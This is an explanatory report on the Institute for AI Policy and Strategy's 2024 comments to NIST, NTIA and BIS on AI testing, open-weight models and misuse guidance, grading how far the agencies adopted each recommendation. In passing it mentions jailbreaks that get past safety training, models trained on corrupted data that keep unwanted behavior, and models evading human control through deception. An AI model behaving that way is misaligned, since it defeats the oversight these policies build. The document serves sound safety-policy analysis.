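# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comments to NTIA, NIST and BIS

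## The consultations and what IAPS filed

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a US think tank that works on risks from advanced AI. In 2024 it was a project of Rethink Priorities, a US nonprofit that gave it a legal and financial home as its fiscal sponsor. That year, several federal agencies were drafting guidance and rules on AI under an order from President Biden, and IAPS sent them written recommendations.

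### How federal consultations work

A US agency that wants outside views publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a deadline for replies. The notice is usually called a request for comment (RFC) if it comes with a draft and a request for information (RFI) if it contains only questions, though agencies use the labels loosely. Anyone can reply, and most agencies post the replies on Regulations.gov, where each consultation has its own public file, called a docket.

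*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 federal dockets on AI and their 2,664 substantive comments. Comments from civil society organizations, a category that would include think tanks, cited about 2.3 times as many sources as business comments of the same length.

An agency's duties to commenters depend on the kind of document it is writing. A rule, or regulation, is a binding requirement that an agency issues to carry out a law passed by Congress. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Courts also expect it to respond to significant comments (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, *DOCKET*, 2026), though it may reject every comment it receives.

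Research is mixed on how often comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will hold up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide.

Spangher and colleagues gathered 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies and used language models to label the outcomes. By their count, agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, agreed in part with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments on provisions they modified and 26% of the comments on provisions they added. These last two figures exclude provisions that agencies left unchanged, so an average comment is less likely to have its wording adopted.

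The three agencies that matter most here were writing three different kinds of document:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance. Its AI guidance is voluntary, so the Act's comment procedure does not apply, and NIST can pass over a comment without giving a reason.
- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It was writing a report, whose recommendations have no legal effect until Congress or an agency acts on them.
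- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, proposed a binding rule. Companies within its scope would have had to comply.

Only BIS, then, would have owed IAPS a response, and BIS never issued a final rule.

### Executive Order 14110

NTIA, NIST and BIS are all part of the Department of Commerce. In 2024 they were working from Executive Order 14110, on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

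The order required NIST to write guidelines for developing safe AI systems, for evaluating and auditing what they can do, and for red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm.

Section 4.6 gave NTIA the narrower job of consulting the public about powerful open-weight models and then reporting to the President on their benefits, their risks and the policy options. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds to an input.

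Under Section 4.2, developers of certain powerful models would have to give the government information, including the results of their red-team tests. BIS drafted its rule to collect this information regularly.

The order's central term is *dual-use foundation model*. It covers an AI model with these features:

- it learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
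- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, a measure of size that counts the learned numbers;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others were enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model with such an ability met the definition even if it had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests.

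The size condition leaves out some models that worry biosecurity specialists. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed to Evo, a biological design tool with 7 billion parameters, in a comment that appears in the notes to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

### The filings

The table lists the responses that IAPS is known to have sent to federal agencies. The first date is when IAPS posted its response, and the others are the months when the agencies' comment periods closed.

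| Date | Agency | What the agency asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | NIST | How to carry out its tasks under the order, including guidance on auditing, evaluation and red-teaming | A risk profile for generative AI (NIST AI 600-1) and a first draft of NIST AI 800-1, both July 2024 |
| July 2024 | Department of Defense | How defense contractors and suppliers could adopt AI for defense applications | – |
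| September 2024 | NIST, through its US AI Safety Institute | Views on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, voluntary guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models | A second draft, January 2025 |
| October 2024 | BIS | Views on a proposed rule requiring reports on advanced AI models and large computing clusters | No final rule |
| March 2025 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | What the administration's AI Action Plan should contain | The AI Action Plan, July 2025 |

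The list of consultation responses on IAPS's website includes four of these five. It omits the earliest, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024), which has a separate entry on the site dated February 19, 2024. IAPS may therefore have responded to other consultations that aren't on the list. The list also includes a response on speeding up American science, which was requested by Senators Heinrich and Rounds rather than an agency.

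In January 2026 NIST asked for views on the security of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf with limited supervision. IAPS's list, as of September 3, 2026, contains no response to that request. Given the known gap in the list, this is only weak evidence that IAPS did not respond, but there is no IAPS text on the subject to compare with anything NIST does next.

### NTIA's request on open-weight models

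The same doubt applies to the one major consultation of 2024 that dealt directly with open weights. NTIA published the request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on February 21, with about forty questions and a deadline of March 27. It asked, for instance, how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after their release. It also asked whether a threshold based on the computation used to build a model, which the order had set at 10^26 operations for some purposes, would remain useful. The agency received 332 comments.

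No comment from IAPS has turned up. The list on its website includes none, and none of the 286 endnotes in NTIA's report names IAPS or Rethink Priorities. Neither record is complete. The one response known to be missing from the website list dates from about a month before NTIA's deadline, so the list is least reliable for this period. The endnotes cite only some of the comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, submitted its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) on the day of the deadline, and no endnote names MIRI either. Only a check of the docket itself, NTIA-2023-0009, could rule out a filing by IAPS. Without a text, there is no IAPS position to compare with NTIA's report.

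NTIA's July 2024 report was the government's fullest statement on open weights that year. It describes three consequences of releasing weights. Users can adapt the model in ways its developer never intended, including by removing its safeguards. The developer can no longer see or stop what users do. People can also run the model on their own machines, which protects their data but makes misuse harder to monitor.

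Commenters disagreed about what to do. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted developers to be free to release weights even for the most advanced models. GitHub, the code-hosting company, said the available evidence did not support government restrictions. MIRI stressed that a release is irreversible, and that there is no reliable way to determine a model's abilities before training or to rule out unexpected ones afterwards. The Johns Hopkins center took a middle position. It wanted the government to have export controls on these models ready, but did not propose imposing them at the time.

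NTIA's own test was marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what exists anyway. The agency made three comparisons: with closed models, with other technologies (including AI models outside the order's definition), and with the weights that developers had already released. On that test it concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government prepare, in three steps:

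1. Collect evidence. The government should encourage audits and disclosures by developers, and compel them if appropriate. It should also support research and draw up indicators and thresholds for particular risks. NTIA cited the reporting under section 4.2(a) of the order as a step already taken in this direction.
2. Evaluate the evidence. This includes tracking how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones, and keeping enough experts in government to judge the results.
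3. Act on the evaluations, by restricting access to models or by other means, once the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits.

The lag between closed and open models gives the government warning time, because a danger that first appears in a closed model will reach open ones later. In their comments, the Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI thought it had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

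An appendix to the report works through an example, the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Evaluators would rate how much training a person still needs when using the model, and how hard the materials are to get. A grid then gives options for each combination of ratings. For example, if a person with a specialized master's degree could build the weapon using the model and legally unrestricted materials from a specialty supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA offered the grid to illustrate the method and did not propose actual thresholds.

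NTIA acknowledged that the plan has a weakness, because evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous ability. That may be soon enough for a closed model, but it is too late for an open one because nobody can recall the weights, as MIRI objected. NTIA's answer depends on the danger appearing in closed models first, and on open models lagging far enough behind for the government to notice and respond.

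### Grading the outcomes

NTIA's conclusion is close to what the Johns Hopkins center had asked for, but that does not show that the center persuaded NTIA. The agency received 331 other comments, held two public events, and could have reached a wait-and-prepare position on its own. Likewise, a match between an IAPS request and a later government text does not show that IAPS influenced the text. Tran and colleagues could not measure influence in the AI dockets they studied, because many of the consultations had produced no regulation to compare with the comments.

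Four grades describe what became of each IAPS request, and none of them is a measure of influence:

- **Adopted:** the agency's later document contains the substance of the request, in whatever words.
- **Partly adopted:** the document contains one part of the request or a weaker version of it, such as an option to consider where IAPS wanted a firm recommendation.
- **Not adopted:** the agency published its document without it.
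- **Never tested:** no final document came, as with the BIS rule. NIST AI 800-1 is a special case, because a second draft followed the comments. Grades for it rest on that draft and are provisional.

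## The February 2024 response to NIST on testing AI models

IAPS dated its response to NIST February 2, 2024, the day the comment period closed. It made seven recommendations, mainly about dual-use foundation models.

### What NIST asked

NIST (2023) published the request on December 21, 2023. The request had three sections: guidelines for AI safety and security, the risks of synthetic content (text, images and other media that AI generates), and global technical standards. IAPS answered only the first section.

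That section covered the order's tasks on evaluation, auditing and red-teaming, as well as its requirement that NIST write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, divides an organization's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

NIST listed possible topics under each task. For red-teaming, these included identifying threat models, internal and external review at different stages of development, and the best mix of skills in a red team. Several of IAPS's recommendations were already on NIST's list, which makes it harder to attribute a later match to IAPS.

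### External scrutiny

The overarching recommendation concerned external scrutiny, IAPS's term for auditing, evaluation and red-teaming by people outside the company that made the model. Developers can test their own models, but IAPS argued that outsiders are needed to verify their claims and to find what they miss. It wanted NIST to recommend four conditions for this work:

- Access. A commercial API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model, may not reveal enough for an accurate test. IAPS proposed "research APIs" that would let testers fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen data) and study related versions of it. Deeper access makes leaks more likely, so it also wanted technical controls to protect the weights and other secrets.
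- Independence. Outside testers should have enough authority to decide the methods and scope of their tests. NIST should write standards on how testers are chosen and paid, and on who decides which results they report. Ideally, a separate body such as an audit oversight board would police conflicts of interest.
- Expertise. Some knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is classified or highly specialized. Developers may need to work with government agencies or pay more for the right people.
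- Resources. Testers need time, money and computing power. As a rough guide to time, IAPS pointed to the six months of evaluation that GPT-4 went through before OpenAI released it. NIST should set minimum standards after consulting evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and the UK AI Safety Institute.

Testers who get their money and computing power from a developer depend on the company they are judging. IAPS acknowledged this in a footnote and suggested that governments could help by providing public funding or computing power, but its recommendation still leaves developers to supply the resources.

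IAPS also wanted NIST's evaluation guidelines to specify outcomes, such as benchmarks for a model's ability to help someone make or obtain CBRN weapons. It wanted them to leave open the methods for drawing out those abilities, because rigid methods may quickly become obsolete. However, two evaluators who use different methods may get different results for the same model.

### Incidents, early safety work and layers of defense

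IAPS wanted developers to have plans for responding to dangerous abilities in their models, much as many companies have plans for responding to attacks on their own systems. The plans would set thresholds that trigger a response and would cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. The responses, which IAPS calls deployment corrections, would go as far as withdrawing a model altogether. Developers would also share their plans with US agencies, so that industry and government could coordinate in a severe incident.

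IAPS also wanted company policies to be comparable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy each explained how the company would handle dangerous abilities, but they used different methods and definitions. IAPS asked NIST to work with developers on common practices, which would also keep the few risk specialists available from duplicating each other's analysis.

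In recommending early safety work, IAPS borrowed the software term "shift left," which means dealing with security earlier in a project. Its example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage of training that uses human judgments to steer a model towards preferred answers. Users can still jailbreak a model trained this way by finding prompts that get around its restrictions. Some models that learned from deliberately corrupted data also keep their unwanted behavior after this training. IAPS concluded that testing a finished model and then fixing it could become more expensive and catch fewer of the major problems.

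The response gave examples of what developers could do sooner. While designing a model, they could adapt the precise behavior specifications that engineers write for self-driving cars. While collecting data, they could remove research on creating or enhancing pathogens. They could also invest in more robust training methods.

The behavior specifications are the hardest of these to put into practice. In aviation, engineers trace each safety requirement to particular lines of code, and the code back to a requirement. IAPS noted that this depends on reviewers who understand what each section of code does, and that nobody could reliably interpret a model's individual weights.

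IAPS also recommended defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection. It wanted the strict version from nuclear power, in which the layers have to fail independently, rather than the looser version common in cybersecurity, which requires only that they overlap.

Its example was the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries. A tsunami disabled several of these at once, which the plant's designers had failed to anticipate. IAPS said the owner should have waterproofed some of them or moved them to higher ground.

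IAPS applied the principle to the search for AI risks. A developer would use several techniques, such as scenario analysis and catalogs of known risks, then assign the work to independent teams and have someone challenge the original analysis. IAPS did not work out which safeguards on a released model would count as independent. That is harder, because a single prompt might get past both a model's training and a filter that relies on a similar model.

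### Kinds of red-teaming

AI companies were using "red-teaming" for very different exercises, so a company could truthfully say that it had red-teamed a model without revealing much about what it had done. IAPS asked NIST to define the different kinds, and described four:

| Kind | Who does it and how | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-house stress testing | The developer's own experts look for unwanted behavior | Microsoft used 20 experts in a first, open-ended round on GPT-4 and Bing, then more than 50 in weekly sprints |
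| Third-party stress testing | Outside specialists look for unwanted behavior in their own fields | OpenAI hired 50 experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours, at about $100 an hour |
| Capture-the-flag events | Organizers invite security researchers or the public to find flaws | About 2,200 people took part at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, with 50 minutes for up to 21 tasks |
| Adversary simulation | Skilled people pursue a malicious goal as a real attacker would | RAND had teams plan biological attacks |

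IAPS did not present the list as complete. People also use the word for automated testing, in which software searches for inputs that make a model misbehave.

IAPS recommended using threat modeling to decide what a red team should look for. A threat model traces, step by step, how an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe, and links the harm to particular abilities, attackers and weaknesses. It helps testers set priorities and makes their assumptions explicit, so other people can check them. Anthropic, for example, began its red-teaming for severe threats by having specialists define the most important ones. METR used its threat modeling as the basis for testing whether models could replicate and adapt on their own. IAPS wanted NIST to explain which methods to use, what expertise they require and how often developers should update the results.

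Adversary simulation puts a threat model into practice to show whether the dangerous answers that stress testing can reveal would give an attacker a practical advantage, which helps to estimate the risk. Because of the cost, IAPS suggested reserving these simulations for threats that could plausibly be catastrophic. It recommended mixed groups of specialists, exercises lasting weeks or months, and a record of each exercise's size and scope. It also advised organizers to consider using a control group.

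### The RAND exercise

IAPS modeled that advice on an exercise by RAND, a US research organization. Fourteen cells of three researchers each played malicious actors planning a biological attack. IAPS described four scenarios and three conditions. Some cells had the internet and one language model, others had the internet and a different model, and the control group had only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight specialists in biology and security then assessed the plans.

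Without a control group, a red team can record that a model gave useful help but can't tell whether a search engine would have helped as much. The comparison with the internet-only cells measures what the model adds, which NTIA later called marginal risk.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the final results of the exercise. According to RAND's summary, the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. RAND had announced the findings on January 25, in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), eight days before the date on IAPS's response. IAPS linked to the final report when it cited the exercise as an example of adversary simulation, but did not mention the result. The result would have been useful context, but omitting it does not undermine the recommendation,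 because a control group is valuable for showing when a model adds little.

The exercise also had so few cells that the result depended heavily on who was in each one. RAND acknowledged this in a passage reproduced in the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. RAND wanted future studies to test more models and involve more researchers. The finding covers only early models and cannot show how much the far more capable models of 2026 would help.

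### What NIST published in July 2024

In late July 2024 NIST published two final documents that cover many of the same topics. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, is the companion document that the request had announced. It describes 12 risks and suggests actions to manage them. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), numbered SP 800-218A, adapts an older NIST framework for secure software to AI and deals only with cybersecurity.

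The table compares each recommendation with the closest passage in AI 600-1. The grades take both documents into account.

| What IAPS asked for | Closest passage in AI 600-1 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| External scrutiny with enough access, independence, expertise and resources | "independent evaluations or assessments" in proportion to the risks | Partly adopted |
| Incident response plans and thresholds for dangerous abilities | "a plan to halt development or deployment" if the risk is unacceptable | Partly adopted |
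| Safety work earlier in development | "review training data for CBRN information" and remove it where appropriate | Adopted |
| Layers of defense that fail independently | None | Not adopted |
| Separate definitions for kinds of red-teaming | "Various types of AI red-teaming may be appropriate, depending on the use case" | Adopted |
| Guidance on threat modeling | "Engage in threat modeling to anticipate potential risks" | Partly adopted |
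| Guidance on adversary simulation | "Conduct adversarial role-playing exercises, GAI red-teaming, or chaos testing" | Partly adopted |

NIST accepted the general idea of external scrutiny but left out most of the conditions. It suggested evaluators with relevant expertise, and said that people who run red-teaming and similar exercises should not be directly involved in developing the same model. A colleague from another team would meet that standard. NIST did not ask developers to provide research APIs or minimum resources, or say who should choose and pay outside testers. It named specific benchmarks for bias but set no outcomes to measure for weapons. Booth and colleagues recommended periodic audits of AI models but did not specify that outsiders should do them.

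The match on incident response is closer. NIST suggested criteria for deactivating a system and procedures for escalating incidents. It also wanted developers of highly capable models to have a response policy for CBRN and cyber abilities before they start building. Booth and colleagues added that organizations should decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

The main gap in NIST's profile is model autonomy, which IAPS had listed alongside weapons and cyberattacks. NIST probably left it out because the profile covers only risks with existing empirical evidence and excludes speculative risks from future systems. The profile also does not ask developers to share their response plans with US agencies in advance.

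NIST clearly adopted the request for earlier safety work, including IAPS's example of removing dangerous information from training data. But IAPS was in effect asking NIST to apply an existing NIST principle to AI. To support the request, it quoted NIST's 2022 secure software framework, which already recommended "shifting left," or addressing security earlier in development. Booth and colleagues kept that framework's passage on security in the design stage and added tasks for checking and filtering training data.

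Neither document recommends layers of defense that fail independently. NIST did recognize the related risk that if many organizations rely on the same model, one flaw can cause all of their systems to fail together. It suggested tracking that risk but did not apply the same reasoning to the safeguards around a single model.

In an appendix, NIST divided red-teaming into four types according to who does the testing: the general public, experts, a combination of the two, or AI working with people. This meets IAPS's request for separate definitions, although the categories differ from IAPS's. NIST did not distinguish a developer's own experts from outside ones, and had no category for adversary simulation. IAPS's other recommendations depend on both distinctions.

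Others were also asking for clearer definitions at the time. In January, Feffer and colleagues asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) whether red-teaming was concrete enough to build regulation on. NIST cited that paper in its profile. In February, experts from companies, government and universities met at a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University to help NIST write its guidelines, according to the university's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

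AI 600-1 included one line on threat modeling, with no explanation of how to do it. Booth and colleagues were more specific, listing threats such as corrupted training data and stolen weights and suggesting updates to the analysis for later versions of a model. The threats they listed are mainly attacks on the model itself, while IAPS was also worried about people using a model to attack others.

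The grade for adversary simulation is generous, because NIST mentioned role-playing only as one of three ways to discover unexpected failures and did not ask for realistic attackers or a control group. Yet elsewhere in the profile it cited RAND's study, which was an adversary simulation, as evidence that language models gave little help beyond a search engine.

These grades do not cover NIST's draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, which NIST listed as part of its work on the order's red-teaming task. The low marks for threat modeling and adversary simulation therefore apply only to the two final documents.

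### What other commenters asked for

Several of IAPS's requests were common. *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order*, written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in their own names, also recommended external scrutiny, threat models and testing throughout development. It called for developers to decide in advance which evaluation results would indicate an unacceptable risk, and to report safety incidents to the authorities.

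The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, filed on the same day as IAPS. CSET (2024) divided red-teaming into three categories based on who controls it. Employees can design and run the tests, they can design tests for outside experts to run, or an independent organization can do both. CSET wanted all three for foundation models. It also recommended rules for reporting serious incidents, and noted that expertise on subjects such as nuclear security may be classified or concentrated in the federal government.

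The requests for independent layers of defense and for attack simulations with a control group were more distinctive, since neither GovAI's published summary nor CSET's response includes them. NIST adopted them the least. Three responses are a small sample, but they suggest that NIST mostly adopted ideas it had already listed itself or heard from several people.

NIST (2024) also published a draft of SP 800-218A on April 29 and took comments on it until June 2, so changes made after February could have come from those comments.

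Stan (2026) later reported, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

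## The comment on NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST, released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-1 in July 2024. NIST (2024) invited comments until September 9. IAPS replied with six recommendations, and AISI published a revised draft in January 2025.

### The July 2024 draft

US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is voluntary guidance for the companies that first develop these models. AISI focused on these developers because they have the most control over a model's abilities, its safeguards and how others can use it. Outside evaluators, government agencies and businesses that build on the model also have a part in managing misuse, but the draft gives them little specific advice.

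The draft guidance covers only deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or create sexual images of real people. It leaves out accidents, bias and false answers. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) acknowledged this focus but called for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

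The draft has seven objectives, in this order:

1. Anticipate potential misuse.
2. Make plans for managing the risk.
3. Manage the risk of model theft.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Bring the risk under control before deploying the model.
6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment.
7. Be appropriately transparent about the risk.

The draft guidance lists 21 practices under its objectives. Each practice has recommendations for carrying it out, and all but one also list records that a developer could share as evidence. Developers may use other practices if they explain why those work at least as well.

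The practices build on each other. Before training a model, a developer writes threat profiles, each combining a dangerous ability, a type of attacker and a harmful task. The developer estimates how much the model would help that attacker compared with existing tools, and predicts the model's abilities from those of similar models. It then sets a limit on acceptable risk for each profile. If theft of the model could push the risk over that limit, the developer should adjust or halt development until its security is good enough.

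Testing can start with cheap automated tasks that are easier than the real harmful ones. If the model fails them, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to more expensive and realistic tests. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. Before concluding that attackers are unlikely to succeed, the developer should check that a well-resourced red team has failed, and allow for any advantage in time or skill that real attackers would have.

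The developer should release the model only if the remaining risk is within its limit, ideally with a margin of safety because attackers keep learning. After release, it should monitor for misuse, prepare for incidents, publish regular reports and protect employees who report problems.

AISI acknowledged that these measurements are uncertain. A model that does well on a biology test may still be of little use to an attacker who lacks a laboratory or a way to spread a pathogen. Few good methods also existed for testing whether safeguards work under real conditions.

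### What IAPS requested

The summary of IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* lists six requests. It explains some of them, but for others it mentions only "several changes" and leaves the details to the full comment. The account and grades below are based on the summary.

IAPS wanted AISI to reorganize the objectives and practices around a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident, so that they would cover it more fully. The July draft already ran roughly from planning to release, but some objectives mixed stages. The objective on theft, for example, combined the decision whether to start development with security measures that have to continue for as long as the model exists. Learning from past incidents was only a small part of the objective on misuse after deployment.

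IAPS also wanted to split the objective on misuse after deployment in two, so that AISI could give developers more guidance on how to respond. Its comment outlined a new objective on responding to misuse. A company that detects misuse through monitoring still has to decide who may restrict access to its model, and on what evidence. IAPS had already urged NIST in February to recommend incident response plans.

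In three of its requests, IAPS asked for fuller guidance on topics already in the draft. It recommended changes to the section on model theft, more ways to use red teams before release, and more advice on collecting information about misuse and being transparent about the risk.

The remaining request concerned affordances, the resources a model is given, such as tools and supporting software. IAPS argued that these help determine what a model can do. It asked AISI to consider assessing a system's abilities both in absolute terms and with particular components, such as scaffolding, the software that organizes a model's work into steps and connects it to tools.

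### An example of affordances

Questions about DNA sequences show why affordances matter. A model without tools has to work through a long string of letters as text, and can easily miss or miscount some. If it can run Python and use standard biology software, it can write a few lines of code to search the sequence exactly.

AISI and its UK counterpart tested this in joint pilot studies. Models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they had access to Python and biology software. In November 2024, US AISI (2024) published a report on one of these tests, which evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The biology tests used LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research.

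US AISI describes two of the formats used in that test. In question answering, the model answered a set of questions, and another model usually graded the answers. In agent tasks, the model worked in a virtual environment with software tools until it finished the task or reached a step limit.

Adding tools does not change the model's weights, so a developer who tests the model only without tools may underestimate what an attacker with ordinary software could do with it. Testing with and without tools also shows how much of the danger comes from the tools, which could help a developer decide whether to offer them to every user.

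### The two drafts compared

US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) renamed the seven objectives but kept their order. AISI also specified that the guidance applies to marginal risk, the test that NTIA had used for open-weight models.

| What IAPS asked for | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives that follow the life cycle | Seven objectives, not matched to stages | The same order, with a diagram that matches objectives to stages | Partly adopted |
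| Tests of abilities together with affordances | Test what an attacker could do by combining the model with other tools | Test the model during training, after training and inside a larger system; examples with and without tools | Adopted |
| A separate objective on responding to misuse | One objective for monitoring and response | One objective for monitoring and response | Not adopted |
| More guidance on model theft | Three practices, including a check before development | Two practices on "unauthorized access," with more references to security standards | Partly adopted |
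| More ways to use red teams before release | Independent outside experts try to get past the safeguards | Red teams may also test the model without safeguards and inside a larger system | Partly adopted |
| More guidance on monitoring and transparency | Monitor distribution channels, publish reports and share incidents with databases | Also track misuse with platforms and police, and handle concerns from the public | Partly adopted |

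All six grades are provisional.

The life-cycle diagram makes the guidance easier to use, but AISI did not reorganize the practices. According to the caption, planning, protecting the model and disclosure may apply at every stage, so the diagram does not show when to do these three. AISI moved slightly towards the post-incident analysis that IAPS wanted. In July it had asked developers to plan how misuse would inform later decisions in cases where they might be unable to restrict access to the model, and in January it extended this to misuse in general.

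The comment and AISI's later guidance match most closely on affordances. AISI advised developers to get the best performance they could in tests, including by adjusting the scaffolding. One appendix lists question answering with and without tools as separate tests, and another suggests that developers disclose which tools a model had. It also warns that users may find better tools after release. However, AISI did not tell developers to run every test with and without tools, and the July draft had already covered the central point about attackers adding tools.

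The January draft is in some ways weaker on responding to misuse. AISI's earlier examples of a planned response were restricting access to the model and strengthening safeguards. The new examples are strengthening safeguards and adding new ones. An appendix still lists restricting access as an option, but the condition for withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version changed from "significant" misuse risk to "sufficiently extreme" risk. The appendix on cyberattacks adds some advice, such as preparing to update detection tools quickly, but this is much less than the separate objective IAPS had outlined.

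The new term "unauthorized access" changed little, because its definition is nearly the same as the earlier one for model theft. The added detail is more useful. AISI pointed developers to specific NIST security standards and suggested controls that require two people to approve access. It also advised developers whose protections depend on preventing model theft to consider whether their security could stop attackers as capable as nation-states. But it reduced the practice of weighing theft risk before development to a single recommendation. IAPS's summary does not specify the changes it wanted, so the grade reflects only the general request for more detail.

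AISI added new tests to its red-teaming guidance but relaxed its position on independence. In the July draft, it told developers to rely on outside experts who were meaningfully independent. In January, it made independence one factor to consider, along with expertise and a diversity of perspectives.

The January draft also describes uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. AISI advised using enough participants to rule out a worrying effect and examining the best performers closely because a small average gain can hide a large gain for a few people. These studies resemble the exercises with control groups that IAPS had recommended in February.

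The January draft also strengthened some transparency recommendations and weakened others. AISI added the results of tests done after deployment to the public reports. In July it had also wanted developers to share information with independent recipients who could hold them accountable, for example by publicly disclosing failures. The January draft leaves this out and emphasizes sharing information with other companies to advance safety research. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked for further guidance on monitoring and on threats from insiders in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its response to the January draft.

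### Additions beyond IAPS's requests

The largest additions were two long appendices that apply the general method to particular threats, one to chemical and biological misuse and the other to cyberattacks. The cyber appendix includes a simple calculation. IAPS did not ask for either appendix in its summary.

Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can attempt 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks, total harm is 1.25 times the baseline, so the model's marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

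AISI cautioned that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The increase could be smaller if the additional targets are harder to break into, or larger if cheaper attacks attract more attackers.

### Competing claims of influence

Several organizations could take credit for the changes. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had responded to the July draft in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the group's earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines across the life cycle. That addition overlaps with IAPS's request to organize the guidance by life cycle. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, went further and said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

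SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, asked for guidance across the whole AI value chain. The January draft added a section on this, with advice for cloud providers, app stores, researchers and others. This is one of the clearest matches between a comment and a later change, but the Center for AI Policy also praised the section, and other commenters may have requested it too.

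The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended a mechanism for reporting incidents after deployment, which is close to IAPS's request on monitoring and transparency. The July draft already contained a practice on sharing reports of misuse with incident databases. In January AISI added other model developers as possible recipients, a small change that either organization could have prompted.

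Like IAPS, CDT and Data & Society (2024), two nonprofits that work on technology and society, wanted stronger advice on red-teaming. In GovAI's comment, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues asked for monitoring that accounts for AI agents, which overlaps with IAPS's interest in monitoring and tools.

A change could also follow a comment without being caused by it. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) discussed risk thresholds, among other topics. The January draft dropped the practice of setting a threshold for each threat profile. Instead, developers match a model's expected abilities to suitable protections, while considering how much risk they are willing to accept. The timing alone doesn't show whether this was what a commenter wanted, since one could have asked for stronger thresholds and another for none.

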